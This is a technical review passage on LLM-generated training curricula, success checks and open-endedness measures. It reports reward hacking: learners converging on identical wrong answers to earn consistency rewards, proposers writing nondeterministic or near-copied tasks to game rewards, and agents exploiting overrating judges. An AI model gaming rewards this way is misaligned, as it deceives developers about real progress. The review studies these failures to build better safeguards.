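After preliminary tests, Faldor and colleagues decided that vision models weren't accurate enough to judge success and used code instead. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how inaccurate the models were. The setup may have contributed, since a robot can hit a rolling log and recover between two snapshots. The prompt also gave conflicting instructions for uncertain cases, telling the model both to make an educated guess and to say that the robot had failed. A model that followed the second instruction would count doubtful successes as failures. Faldor and colleagues expected vision models to become good enough eventually.

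### SIMA 2's self-improvement

By December 2025, Google DeepMind was using a model's judgement of videos both as the success check and as the reward. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. To make the agent, the team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, mainly on recordings of people playing.

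That training was necessary because Gemini was poor at playing by itself. On tasks from the training games, the ordinary Flash-Lite model succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. The team bet that Gemini could nevertheless suggest sensible tasks and recognise when the agent had done them, and built a loop around those two abilities:

1. Gemini proposes a task that the agent can probably do from its current situation. It runs alongside the game, so it can change the task as the agent plays.
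2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
4. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts.
5. The proposer receives the agent's results and can assign more practice in its weak skills.

Gemini scores each attempt against written criteria, including whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. To develop these criteria, the team collected a small set of videos, asked people which of two attempts was better, and adjusted the prompt until Gemini's scores matched their choices. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

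The main test used ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, which was not part of the agent's earlier training. The team first left out the task proposer and used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop. For comparison, the team recorded people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

At the start, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated practice and training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded the human average. Its new skills included putting out a campfire and finding a rain collector, an object it hadn't previously recognised.

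These scores come from the same Gemini model that provided the reward. If that model overlooked some kind of mistake, the agent could have learned to make it, and the graph would still show improvement. The team had already used automatic tests for ASKA, based on on-screen text, to compare the original agent with its predecessor. Results from those tests after self-improvement would have been much stronger evidence, but the team reports only Gemini's scores. It also doesn't report how often Gemini agreed with people on new videos.

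The comparison with people is even weaker, because the score is higher for more direct attempts and the agent trained specifically to raise that score. A person who looks around before walking to the rain collector may get a lower score for an equally successful attempt.

The next experiment added the task proposer. The team asked Gemini to focus on skills needed to progress in ASKA, such as gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The agent struggled at first with the crafting menu, which differs a lot from the ones in its training games. The proposer assigned more practice with it, and the agent eventually learned to use it.

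People then gave the trained agent instructions and measured how far it could get through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings in an hour. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 agent or its predecessor, SIMA 1, and built a shelter. This is better evidence of learning than the scores on the fixed tasks, because the agent had to make actual progress in the game. However, a person chose each step, so the test doesn't show that the agent could plan the steps itself.

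The experiment also doesn't show how much the proposer contributed, because the team compared the trained agent with agents that had never practised in ASKA. To isolate the proposer's effect, the team would have needed to give another copy of the agent the same amount of practice on random tasks or on a list of tasks written by a person.

The team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces an interactive scene from a text description or an opening image. Nobody programs the objects in these worlds, so code can't check whether a task is done by reading their positions. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy shop. The agent practised in city scenes and improved its scores on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more.

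The team then tested the agent in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. Its scores improved on most of those tasks too, such as walking to a red mushroom, so it is unlikely that the agent had only memorised the city scenes. But Gemini also scored these attempts, so any habit that Gemini rewarded by mistake in the city could have raised the scores in the natural landscapes as well. The team describes the experiment as a preliminary step.

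SIMA 2 shows that vision models had become useful for judging success by 2025, but not how accurate they were. Judging is also harder in SIMA 2 than in OMNI-EPIC because the judge's score is used as the reward, so training favours any behaviour that the judge overrates. OMNI-EPIC's success check is separate from the reward and only has to recognise the behaviour that training happens to produce.

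### Testing a success check

The simplest way to test a success check is to run it while the learner does nothing, and then while it acts at random. In OMNI-EPIC's correct version of the cube task, the program places the cube and the zone at random, so the cube starts inside the zone in about 1% of episodes. A robot that never moves would pass those episodes. The test would also reveal much larger problems, such as a check that always passes.

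The next step is to create some clear successes and near misses by hand. For the cube task, a tester could put the cube in the zone with the robot outside, then put the robot in the zone with the cube outside. The faulty version gets both wrong. The most informative near misses satisfy part of the description, like touching the wall without climbing it. If a person can control the learner, having them try the task is also useful. In the agent's earlier training, the SIMA Team similarly kept only tasks that a person could complete within the time limit.

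A tester should also undo each success and run the check again. If the task is to put a brick in its bin, for example, the check should fail after the tester takes the brick out. Tasks that only require something to happen once, such as scoring a goal, are an exception.

A check can also pass falsely when its condition is met only for a moment. The SIMA Team's automatic tests detect success from text on the screen, and an agent that clicks through menus at random may bring up the right text by accident. The team therefore requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds. For some tasks, it also limits how many actions the agent may take after finishing, to test whether the agent recognises that it is done. A generated check could similarly require a cube to stay in its zone for two seconds.

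These tests catch mistakes that someone has thought of. To find the others, people need to watch some of the learner's attempts, both passes and failures, without being told how each was judged. If they watch 60 randomly chosen passes and find no false ones, the true share of false passes is probably below 5%. Reviewers also make mistakes, which is why the SIMA Team collects five independent ratings for each video in its human evaluations. Reviewers should watch new attempts during training, especially after a sudden jump in the success rate, because a learner may discover a loophole only after it has become fairly skilled.

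It also helps to use two different checks, such as code and a vision model. Suppose each check accepts 10% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both to pass would accept only 1% of failed attempts, but it would reject 19% of successful ones. A better rule is to store a skill only if both checks pass, record a failure only if both fail, and otherwise try again or ask a person. In practice the errors will often be related, especially if both checks rely on the same vague description, so the improvement will be smaller.

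The archive should keep a video or a record of object positions for each attempt, along with the verdict. If someone later finds a fault in a check, they can run the corrected check on the old attempts and see which skills the learner never had. They can then retest any later tasks that built on those skills.

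## Training the task designer along with the learner

In most of the systems described so far, the task proposer is a language model whose weights never change. GPT-4 in Voyager and Qwen3-235B in DiCode adapted to the learner only through their prompts. A developer can instead train the proposer during the run, or use a single model that both designs and practises the tasks. The proposer can then get better at designing tasks for a particular learner, but it can also get better at producing tasks that earn a reward and teach nothing, so the choice of reward matters a lot.

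### A designer that saves its own tools

A language model can improve as a designer without any change to its weights. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes SimCoder, a coding agent that builds 3D scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 by calling ready-made functions to place streets, buildings and objects. A program checks each scene for collisions and floating objects, and a vision model compares screenshots with the request. When a kind of fault recurs, SimCoder writes a new function or a page of instructions for dealing with it and saves this for later scenes. Voyager built its skill library in much the same way, but SimCoder's library belongs to the designer rather than the learner.

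On nine test scenes, a plain coding agent scored 0.16 out of 1 for quality. The ready-made functions raised the score to 0.45, the checks raised it to 0.55, and the saved tools raised it to 0.76.

The researchers then used SimCoder to teach navigation to Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026. The engine's map of walkable ground guarantees that a route exists, and success depends only on the distance to the target, so these tasks avoid most of the faults in OMNI-EPIC's generated checks. The tasks had eight difficulty levels, and the higher levels had longer routes and denser obstacles. After each batch, the learner turned its failures into short rules, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it, and added them to its prompt. If its average success rate passed the level's threshold, SimCoder built the next batch at a harder level.

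On a separate navigation benchmark, this learner succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% for a learner that practised at one fixed difficulty and 50% for one that had no practice. The fixed-difficulty learner stopped improving about halfway through training.

This is good evidence for raising the difficulty as the learner improves. As in Eurekaverse, though, the decision to move up a level needed only a simple rule, not a language model. The platform can also pass on details of how the learner failed, but this experiment used only the success rate. The learner trained at a fixed difficulty stayed at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, so it never practised on the harder levels.

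### A learner that designs its own training

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used one model as both task designer and learner. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025, learned a puzzle in which several agents must cross a grid to their own goals without colliding or stepping into holes. The model writes out every agent's moves in advance, and an agent may wait to let another pass.

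A program generates the puzzles from a configuration with three numbers for each of eight map sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10. The numbers set the share of training puzzles at that size, the share of cells that are holes, and the share of puzzles in which an agent has to wait. Training ran for three rounds of 4,000 puzzles, starting with a random configuration. After each round, the model received a count of its failures by map size and type, along with earlier configurations and their results, and then wrote the next round's configuration.

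All the training puzzles had two agents. Chen and colleagues tested the model on puzzles with three, four and five agents, and the table shows the share of valid plans.

| | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.2% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one random configuration | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
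| Qwen3-4B, with the untrained model as designer | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with its current version as designer | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the 4-billion-parameter model designs environments better than much larger models. However, their tables appear to compare the models as puzzle solvers. The results show that a small model that has practised on thousands of puzzles can beat larger models that haven't. Comparing the models as designers would require having GPT-5.4 write the configurations for Qwen3-4B's training.

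The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because only the designer differs. The trained version designed better training than the original model, whose designs were barely better than a random configuration with four or five agents. In its first redesign, the original model put every puzzle on the four smallest maps. The trained version kept all eight sizes but gave only 5% of the puzzles to the largest. In the next round it cut that share to 3% and moved some practice to 7×7 maps, which were then at the edge of what it could solve.

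Chen and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. That is plausible, but training may instead have made the model better at reasoning about grids, which would help it design for any learner. Having it write configurations for a different model would separate the two explanations. The tables also don't show the variation across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

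The designer's prompt mattered as much as its training. When Chen and colleagues added a description of the training algorithm and reward, the results fell to 38.8%, 24.8% and 14.2%, below those for the random configuration. In another version, when the model was given its earlier summary of why it had chosen a configuration, it followed that summary even if the new failure counts supported a different choice. A designer seems to work better from recent results than from its own account of them.

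Qwen3-4B was trained only to solve puzzles and was never rewarded for its designs, which improved as a side effect. It also couldn't write a broken puzzle, because it controlled only 24 numbers and a separate program did the rest. A model that writes its own tasks freely and is rewarded for them has neither protection.

### Rewarding difficulty and diversity

Most experiments with rewarded proposers are in mathematics and programming, where an attempt takes seconds. *Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one language model to write short programming tasks and then solve them. In one type of task, the model writes a program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the model has to predict the output. The basic reward for the proposer depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

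reward = 1 − s if at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 if none does

This reward favours harder tasks than the learnability score does. If the learner's true success rate on a task is p and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, the reward is highest for tasks that the learner solves about 26% of the time. With 32 attempts, that figure falls to about 11%, because a very hard task is then more likely to be solved at least once.

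Training the proposer this way may add little. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the method with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model, and also trained a version with no reward for proposing. In that version, the proposals still changed as the shared model learned to solve problems, as they did for Chen and colleagues. Its average score rose from 46.6% to 55.0% on programming tests and from 40.5% to 48.0% on mathematics. The version with the difficulty reward scored 56.9% and 47.7%. These differences are uncertain because the version without the reward was trained only once.

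The proposer can keep earning the reward with the same kind of tricky question. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang et al., 2025) therefore adds a reward for diversity. One model both proposes and solves mathematics problems, starting from "What is 1+1?" The most common answer among several attempts counts as correct. The proposer earns the most for problems on which about 70% of the attempts agree. It earns extra for long solutions and for problems whose embeddings are far from those of all earlier problems.

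OpenSIR raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model, from 25.6% to 29.6% on seven mathematics tests. Without the diversity reward, the score was 26.8%, and the problems covered 3,328 concepts instead of 5,914. In a third version, Kwan and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the learner, which scored 25.9%. The frozen proposer's problems were harder on average, and their difficulty varied much more during training.

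That result favours training the proposer, but the frozen proposer was a small model that was poor at writing problems. A strong frozen model that receives the learner's results could still work well, as one did in DiCode.

OpenSIR also shows why rewarding harder problems can go wrong. Kwan and colleagues tried accepting problems when at least 10% of the attempts agreed, instead of 50%. The share of problems for which GPT-5 confirmed the system's answer fell from 71% to 42%, and the learner's mathematics score fell to 26.0%. Many of the problems that looked hard were badly posed or had the wrong answer.

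### How a trained designer goes wrong

Goodhart's law applies to all of these rewards. If a frozen model writes a useless task, the learner wastes some practice. A model that is still being trained may be rewarded for the same task, in which case it writes more like it, and the learner's next results come from a worse set of tasks.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) traced this process in a system like Absolute Zero, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Normally, a task enters training only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With this filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to 67–71% with each of three reward combinations. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% with all four combinations tested.

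The collapse happened in two ways. In some runs, the learner earned reward when its 16 answers to a question agreed. It soon learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. In the other runs, the learner earned reward for matching the program's real output. The proposer then began writing programs whose output changed from one execution to the next, so there was no stable answer to learn. This second collapse didn't occur in a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output.

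Letting even a few faulty programs through the filter was harmful too. Pu and colleagues trained one model with the full filter for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the faulty programs. By step 500 its accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for a model that kept the full filter. But even a perfect filter didn't keep the system learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposals qualified as new training tasks, and the learner stopped improving once it had exhausted the old ones.

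A game environment would need a much broader filter. OMNI-EPIC's solid water would pass a test for consistent output because it behaves the same way on every run. Many games are also random by design, so a filter would have to fix the random seed before comparing two runs. The programming result is therefore a reason to build checks like the scripted robots and hand-made near misses suggested earlier, especially before training a proposer on the outcomes.

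### Rewarding the learner's measured improvement

A developer can find out which tasks are useful by training the learner on them and measuring the results. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a system that does this. The researchers started with competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Training directly on such problems achieves little because the model almost never earns a reward.

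SOAR uses two copies of the model, one as proposer and one as learner:

1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. It never receives the hard problems.
2. For each set, four copies of the learner train on the questions for ten short updates.
3. Each copy attempts a sample of the hard problems. The proposer's reward for the set is the average gain in accuracy over the learner's previous version.
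4. The learner then returns to its previous version, unless recent gains have averaged more than one percentage point. In that case, one of the improved copies replaces it.

Sundaram and colleagues then trained a new learner on the best questions along with half of the hard problems, and tested it on the other half. It solved 18.9% of the test problems from MATH, a standard collection, at least once in 32 attempts. A learner trained only on hard problems solved 9.6%, or 12.4% when it made four times as many attempts during training.

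They also trained proposers with the difficulty reward, using the same model and procedure. Learners that practised on these proposers' questions did worse on average, and the questions from one of the three proposers led to little or no progress. The questions had also become repetitive. On a measure that estimates the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions, the difficulty-rewarded proposers scored 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and between 32 and 35 for SOAR's proposers, which had no explicit reward for diversity. Repetitive questions presumably stop helping the learner after a while, so rewarding improvement discourages them.

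Many of SOAR's useful questions had wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 63% of the best questions as well posed but only 33% of their solutions as fully correct. The proposers rewarded for difficulty gave correct solutions 55% of the time, but their questions taught the learner less. This is consistent with Pu and colleagues' result because SOAR still tests the learner on real problems with correct answers, so a batch of questions that taught bad habits would earn its proposer a low reward.

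Questions from the untrained proposer sometimes helped the learner as much as those from the trained one, so training mainly made good results more reliable. Ordinary problems written by people worked better than SOAR's questions. On MATH, SOAR's questions achieved about three-quarters of the gain from adding 6,750 real training problems, and a random 128 of those problems worked about as well as the full set. SOAR is most useful when no easier problems are available.

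The main drawback is the amount of computation required. One run used 32 high-end graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours to train a proposer and a learner with 3 billion parameters each.

### Cheaper estimates of improvement

The method in *CompassPlay* estimates a task's value without training a copy of the learner. For a task and its solution, a program computes the gradient g_task, the direction in weight space that describes how training on the task would change the learner. It does the same for a set of reference problems and rewards the proposer for the similarity of the two directions:

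reward = cos(g_task, g_ref)

If the directions match, a small training step on the task should also improve the learner on the reference problems. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this method scored 58.4% on programming and 50.4% on mathematics, beating the difficulty reward on both. Some of the gain came from extra computation. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the differences were only about 1 point on programming and 0.7 on mathematics.

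The researchers also ran a version of SOAR, which used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, while their own method used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps. The SOAR learner ended up worse at programming than when it started. This is weak evidence against SOAR because they ran it only once, for a tenth of the original number of steps, and had to change several parts of it.

The reward that took less computation also had a loophole. In a separate test on theorem proving, the proposer received a theorem that the learner had already proved, and the reference direction came from that theorem's proof. The easiest way to match it was to propose the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original, and the share of copies fell below 0.5%. The proposer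 could not copy the reference problems in the programming test because it never received them.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reduces computation in another way. A small predictor uses a language model's internal activity to estimate how often the learner would solve a task, so the learner doesn't have to attempt it. The estimates were good enough to train a task proposer. But the predictor stayed fixed while the proposer changed, so the estimates could become less reliable. With continued training, the proposer also came to generate tasks on only a narrow range of topics.

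### Choosing between a frozen and a trained designer

For games and simulations, it is usually better to start with a strong frozen model. Such a model already contains a good deal of information about what makes a task hard, and a developer can replace it when a better one comes out. The trained proposers described here were mostly compared with untrained models of the same size, but a developer can often use a far more capable model and include the learner's results in its prompt.

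Measuring improvement the way SOAR does would be very slow in most simulators. SOAR trains 16 copies of the learner for every update to the proposer, and a full run has up to 200 updates, for a total of up to 3,200 short training runs. At OMNI-EPIC's rate of about an hour per task, that many runs would take more than four months on the same hardware. Shorter training would reduce the time, but a robot might not learn enough in a few minutes to show which tasks were useful.

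As a compromise, the learner can also act as the designer, without a reward for its designs. This takes little extra compute, worked for Chen and colleagues, and avoids most of the incentive to produce degenerate tasks. But the learner has to be a language model, which rules out the small neural networks that play Craftax or control OMNI-EPIC's robot. The approach is safest when the model can only adjust a tested generator.

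Training a proposer for its own reward makes more sense when attempts take little compute, a strict filter can reject broken tasks, and the developer has a measure of progress that the proposer can't influence. DiCode has such a measure in Craftax itself, but OMNI-EPIC has none. A developer could write a separate set of test tasks for OMNI-EPIC, but rewarding the proposer for progress on them would pull the curriculum towards those tasks and make it less open-ended.

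It may be better to keep the test tasks out of the reward and use them only to monitor training. If the learner gets worse at them while the proposer's reward keeps rising, the developer can stop the run and return to an earlier version of both models. The developer should report test results separately for each type of task, because an average can hide a sharp drop in one of them. When Pu and colleagues let in 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy on the task they were training fell to 0.4%, but the average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level.

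## Measuring whether a run still produces new tasks, and finding why it stopped

Test scores can show that a learner is getting worse, but not whether the proposer can still produce new tasks. The success rate during training doesn't show this either, because a curriculum can keep it near 50% by making tasks harder as the learner improves or by endlessly rearranging tasks of the same difficulty. Researchers have therefore tried to count or map the new tasks directly.

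### Counting the tasks a run creates and solves

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it meets two conditions:

- When the program creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every learner from the run so far, including retired ones.
- A learner in the run eventually solves it.

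The first condition excludes courses that an earlier walker could cross, and the second excludes impossible ones. The total cannot fall, so a stalled run shows up as a flat line.

Wang and colleagues used ANNECS to compare the original POET with an improved version. The original describes each course with a handful of settings, such as stump height. The improved version uses a small neural network to calculate the height of the ground at every point, and this network can grow during the run, so it can produce ground of almost any shape. They ran each version five times. A run of the improved version lasted 60,000 iterations and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two versions had similar counts at first, but after about 20,000 iterations the original's count levelled off, while the improved version's kept rising at a nearly constant rate.

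"Enhanced POET" explains that the original POET stopped producing new tasks because it had run out of obstacles its settings could describe. That is plausible, but the improved algorithm also had a new measure of novelty and a stricter rule for transferring walkers between environments. Running it with the old settings for the full 60,000 iterations would have shown whether the settings were the cause.

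ANNECS doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning, and it depends on the accuracy of the success check. Suppose a check wrongly passes 9% of failures, as gpt-3.5-turbo did in LMA3, and the program counts a task as solved after one pass. An impossible task would have a 91% chance of being counted as solved within 25 attempts.

### OMNI-EPIC's run of 200 tasks

OMNI-EPIC's short training runs could show only some of the tasks it would propose, so Faldor and colleagues also ran it for 200 iterations without training. They left out tasks whose code never worked and assumed that the robot could learn the rest. Claude 3 Opus proposed new tasks on that assumption, and GPT-4o still rejected those it judged uninteresting.

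The tasks fell into a few broad groups. In one, the robot kicked a ball into a goal, at first with nothing in the way and later past moving obstacles. In others, it pushed objects to marked places or crossed platforms and rough ground. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but many of the later ones had moving platforms, buttons or levers. In one of the most elaborate tasks, the robot set and cleared four tables in a restaurant while customers came and went.

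Some tasks were close variations of one another, including several that involved fetching an object and bringing it back. One of these took place in connected rooms with a five-minute limit, another on two levels joined by a ramp with a three-minute limit, and a third outdoors. Faldor and colleagues regard them as interesting variations that could make a robot more adaptable. That may be right, but this run did not test it.

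At least four of the tasks published in full require the robot to pick up or carry things, which it can't do and which Claude's instructions ruled out. In the restaurant task, it has to stack dishes. In the outdoor task, the ball is described as too heavy to push all the way, so the robot has to lift it. With real training, these tasks would have entered the archive as failures and probably discouraged similar proposals. Instead, they entered as successes that Claude could build on. The run therefore shows how varied Claude's suggestions are when nothing corrects them, but not whether a robot could follow the curriculum.

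### Counting cells on a map of tasks

To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues turned each task's description and code into an embedding with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, laid a grid over the result and counted the cells that contained at least one task. They compared three versions of the system, with three untrained runs each:

- the full system
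- a version without the archive
- a version without the request for interesting tasks and without the interest filter

The full system filled more cells than either of the others on all five grids, from coarse to fine. In the shorter runs with training, the trend was the same, but the differences weren't always statistically significant.

Faldor and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the untrained runs, using a Mann-Whitney test, which compares rankings. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest p-value an exact version of this test can give is 1/20, or 1/10 if the test allows for a difference in either direction. This holds even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The reported value must come from an approximation or from pooling the data. The difference may well be real, but three runs per method are too few to establish it that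 firmly.

The map also leaves out most of the information in the embeddings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applied two embedding models, including the one used for the map, to thousands of metaphors written by language models. Two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 dimensions. The figures for robot tasks may differ, but two quite different tasks could easily share a cell, and a task could reach a new cell just because its code is written differently.

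A high variety score can even come from noise. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among random mutations. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured variety by how widely the embeddings of the pictures' captions were spread. The highest-scoring version reached 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. But 10–20% of its pictures were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, and these had the most widely spread captions.

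### A language model as judge in both the system and the measure

Faldor and colleagues also added a third condition to ANNECS and called the result ANNECS-OMNI. A new task counts only if a language model rates it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. They ran each of the three versions five times with real training, and the full system scored significantly higher than the other two.

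This comparison is partly circular. In the full system, GPT-4o had already removed tasks it classified as uninteresting before any training began. The measure then used a language model to make nearly the same judgement about the remaining tasks. ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical for the full system, which Faldor and colleagues take as a sign that every learned task was interesting. It could equally mean that the two judgements agree. The third condition did not lower the full system's score, so it could only lower the scores of the other versions.

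The full system also scored highest on ordinary ANNECS, which is better evidence because that measure doesn't include a judgement of whether tasks are interesting. The interest filter may help raise this score because a near-copy of a solved task is often too easy to count toward it.

An independent judge would make ANNECS-OMNI more convincing. People could rate tasks from all three versions without knowing which version produced them. Another option is the novelty measure from *Enhanced POET*, which doesn't require judging what is interesting. The program tests all existing learners on each environment and ranks them by score. An environment is new if its ranking differs from those of earlier environments. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first where there are high stumps.

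OMNI-EPIC already keeps a separate network for each learned task, so it has learners to rank. The method would work best among related tasks, such as crossing different bridges. If every network fails at a new task, the ranking is uninformative. Testing them all also takes more compute as the archive grows.

Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC kept creating new and interesting tasks without stagnation for as long as they could run it. The count kept rising, but the robot learned a shrinking share of the tasks it attempted, so the count must have been rising more slowly per attempt by the end. A run of about 25 tasks is also too short to rule out a later plateau. For example, the original POET would have looked about as open-ended as its successor if Wang and colleagues had stopped after 15,000 iterations.

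### Testing on a fixed target and a longer run

DiCode avoids having to judge whether tasks are interesting by testing the learner on Craftax itself. Mitsides and colleagues saved 50 versions of the learner during training and tested each on the same unseen worlds to track its score. But the score can keep rising after the proposer stops producing new kinds of levels, because the learner is still improving on old ones. It can also stay flat while the learner picks up worthwhile skills that Craftax doesn't require.

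Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), in *CODE-SHARP*, combined a fixed target with a growing archive, in a much longer run than OMNI-EPIC's. Their system gives a language model a game's source code and has it write skills as short programs. Each program contains a success condition and a list of prerequisites that refer to earlier skills. A single network, the learner, practises every skill. If the learner is assigned to make a stone pickaxe but has no stone, the program sends it to the skill for mining stone, which may send it to the skill for making a wooden pickaxe. A new skill enters the archive only if the learner's success rate on it rises by at least five percentage points during a trial.

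The long run in Craftax lasted about three days, with 100 rounds of proposals and 2 billion training steps. Bornemann and colleagues kept the learner's health above a minimum so that early deaths wouldn't hide its other skills. On average, the archive reached 90 skills, covering four of the game's nine floors. In one inventive sequence, the learner explores the dark mines by repeatedly walking to the edge of the lit area and placing a torch there, which extends the light.

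The learner was tested on four groups of tasks that it hadn't trained on, with a language model writing a plan that called on the learned skills. Its average score was 50.5, compared with 47.9 for a learner trained on the game's own rewards and then on each of the four groups. When the plan could use only skills found by a certain point in the run, later cutoffs gave higher scores. Scores for crafting and the dungeon rose first, followed by those for navigation and the mines.

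This is better evidence of continued progress than a count of tasks, because later skills had to be useful for something outside the archive. It still isn't evidence of endless progress, because the game has only nine floors and the run ended before the skills covered them all. Bornemann and colleagues also report that the skills became more complex, but they calculate a skill's complexity by adding up the complexity of its prerequisites. By that definition, any skill built on an earlier one counts as more complex, so the increase adds little evidence beyond the test results.

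### Has the run levelled off, or did the budget run out?

A developer should first plot the number of new tasks solved against the number of proposals and against the amount of training. If the count is still rising when the run ends, the budget limited the run, but the plot doesn't show whether a plateau was close.

A final stretch with no new solved tasks can be judged only against the earlier rate. If 60% of proposals used to become new solved tasks, ten in a row without one would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times. If the rate had already fallen to 5%, ten in a row without one would happen about 60% of the time, so the developer should wait longer before looking for a cause.

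A slower rise in the number of solved tasks isn't necessarily the start of a plateau. In *Enhanced POET*, the count rose more slowly after 30,000 iterations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses taking longer to solve rather than to a lack of new ones. A developer can check for this by recording how much training each solved task needed. If that amount is growing and agents are still improving on the unsolved tasks, more training should produce more solved tasks.

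If the line really is flat, the next step is to save the run and restart several copies from that point, changing one thing in each. The table lists five possible causes in a sensible order for testing.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong success check | Verdicts don't match the recordings, or success jumps suddenly | People judge a sample of recordings without seeing the verdicts, and the developer recounts |
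| Repetitive proposals | New tasks get closer to old ones, and the filter rejects more of them | Keep the archive and learner fixed, change the prompt or model, and count distinct proposals |
| Missing feedback | The proposer keeps suggesting tasks that the learner has mastered or repeatedly failed | Add the learner's results to one copy's prompt and another learner's results to a second copy's |
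| Learner can't acquire the skill | Tasks vary and the checks are right, but success stays near zero | Keep the tasks fixed and change the training time, the starting help or the learner |
| Limits of the simulator or code interface | Different descriptions produce nearly the same program | Have a person try to write new tasks with the same interface, then add one new mechanic |

The success check comes first because every other sign depends on its results. It can create a false plateau by marking successful attempts as failures, or hide a real plateau by accepting failed attempts, as several of OMNI-EPIC's checks could.

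### How quickly language models repeat themselves

Most of the evidence on repetition comes from writing and art, but it gives a fair idea of what to expect from a proposer. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Many other metaphors appeared, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but much of this variety came from answers that offered several at once. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other requests may produce less repetition.

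Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models from three families a test of divergent word association. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three families.

Rare ideas do turn up with enough samples. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but novel ones appeared in large samples, and for unusual prompts the variety approached that of human poets. In a test from *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered up to 200 times, and the number of distinct answers levelled off much more slowly when the model reasoned each time in a language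 chosen at random from about 100.

Repeated proposals may slow a curriculum run without ending it. Proposing a task usually takes far less computation than training on it, so a developer could request 100 proposals and discard 99 repeats, as long as the filter detects the new one.

Long runs are riskier because the model keeps receiving its own earlier output. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) covers 15 long simulations of language models interacting with each other. Their output quickly narrowed and stayed close in meaning to where it began, even after hundreds of rounds. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length remained more varied. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) examines two systems that improve programs by showing Qwen3-8B its earlier attempts. In a diagnostic test, both did worse than the model alone. The paper's explanation is that the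 prompt kept bringing back the same misleading reasoning.

Earle and colleagues' Picbreeder experiment is the closest to an archive of tasks. Each version ran for 2,000 sessions, with six repeats. In a session, Gemini started from an earlier picture or from scratch, chose among mutations for 20 generations, and published the result. Without added randomness, the archives were likely to contain dozens of trivial variations on the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Gemini also tended to start from the same few pictures.

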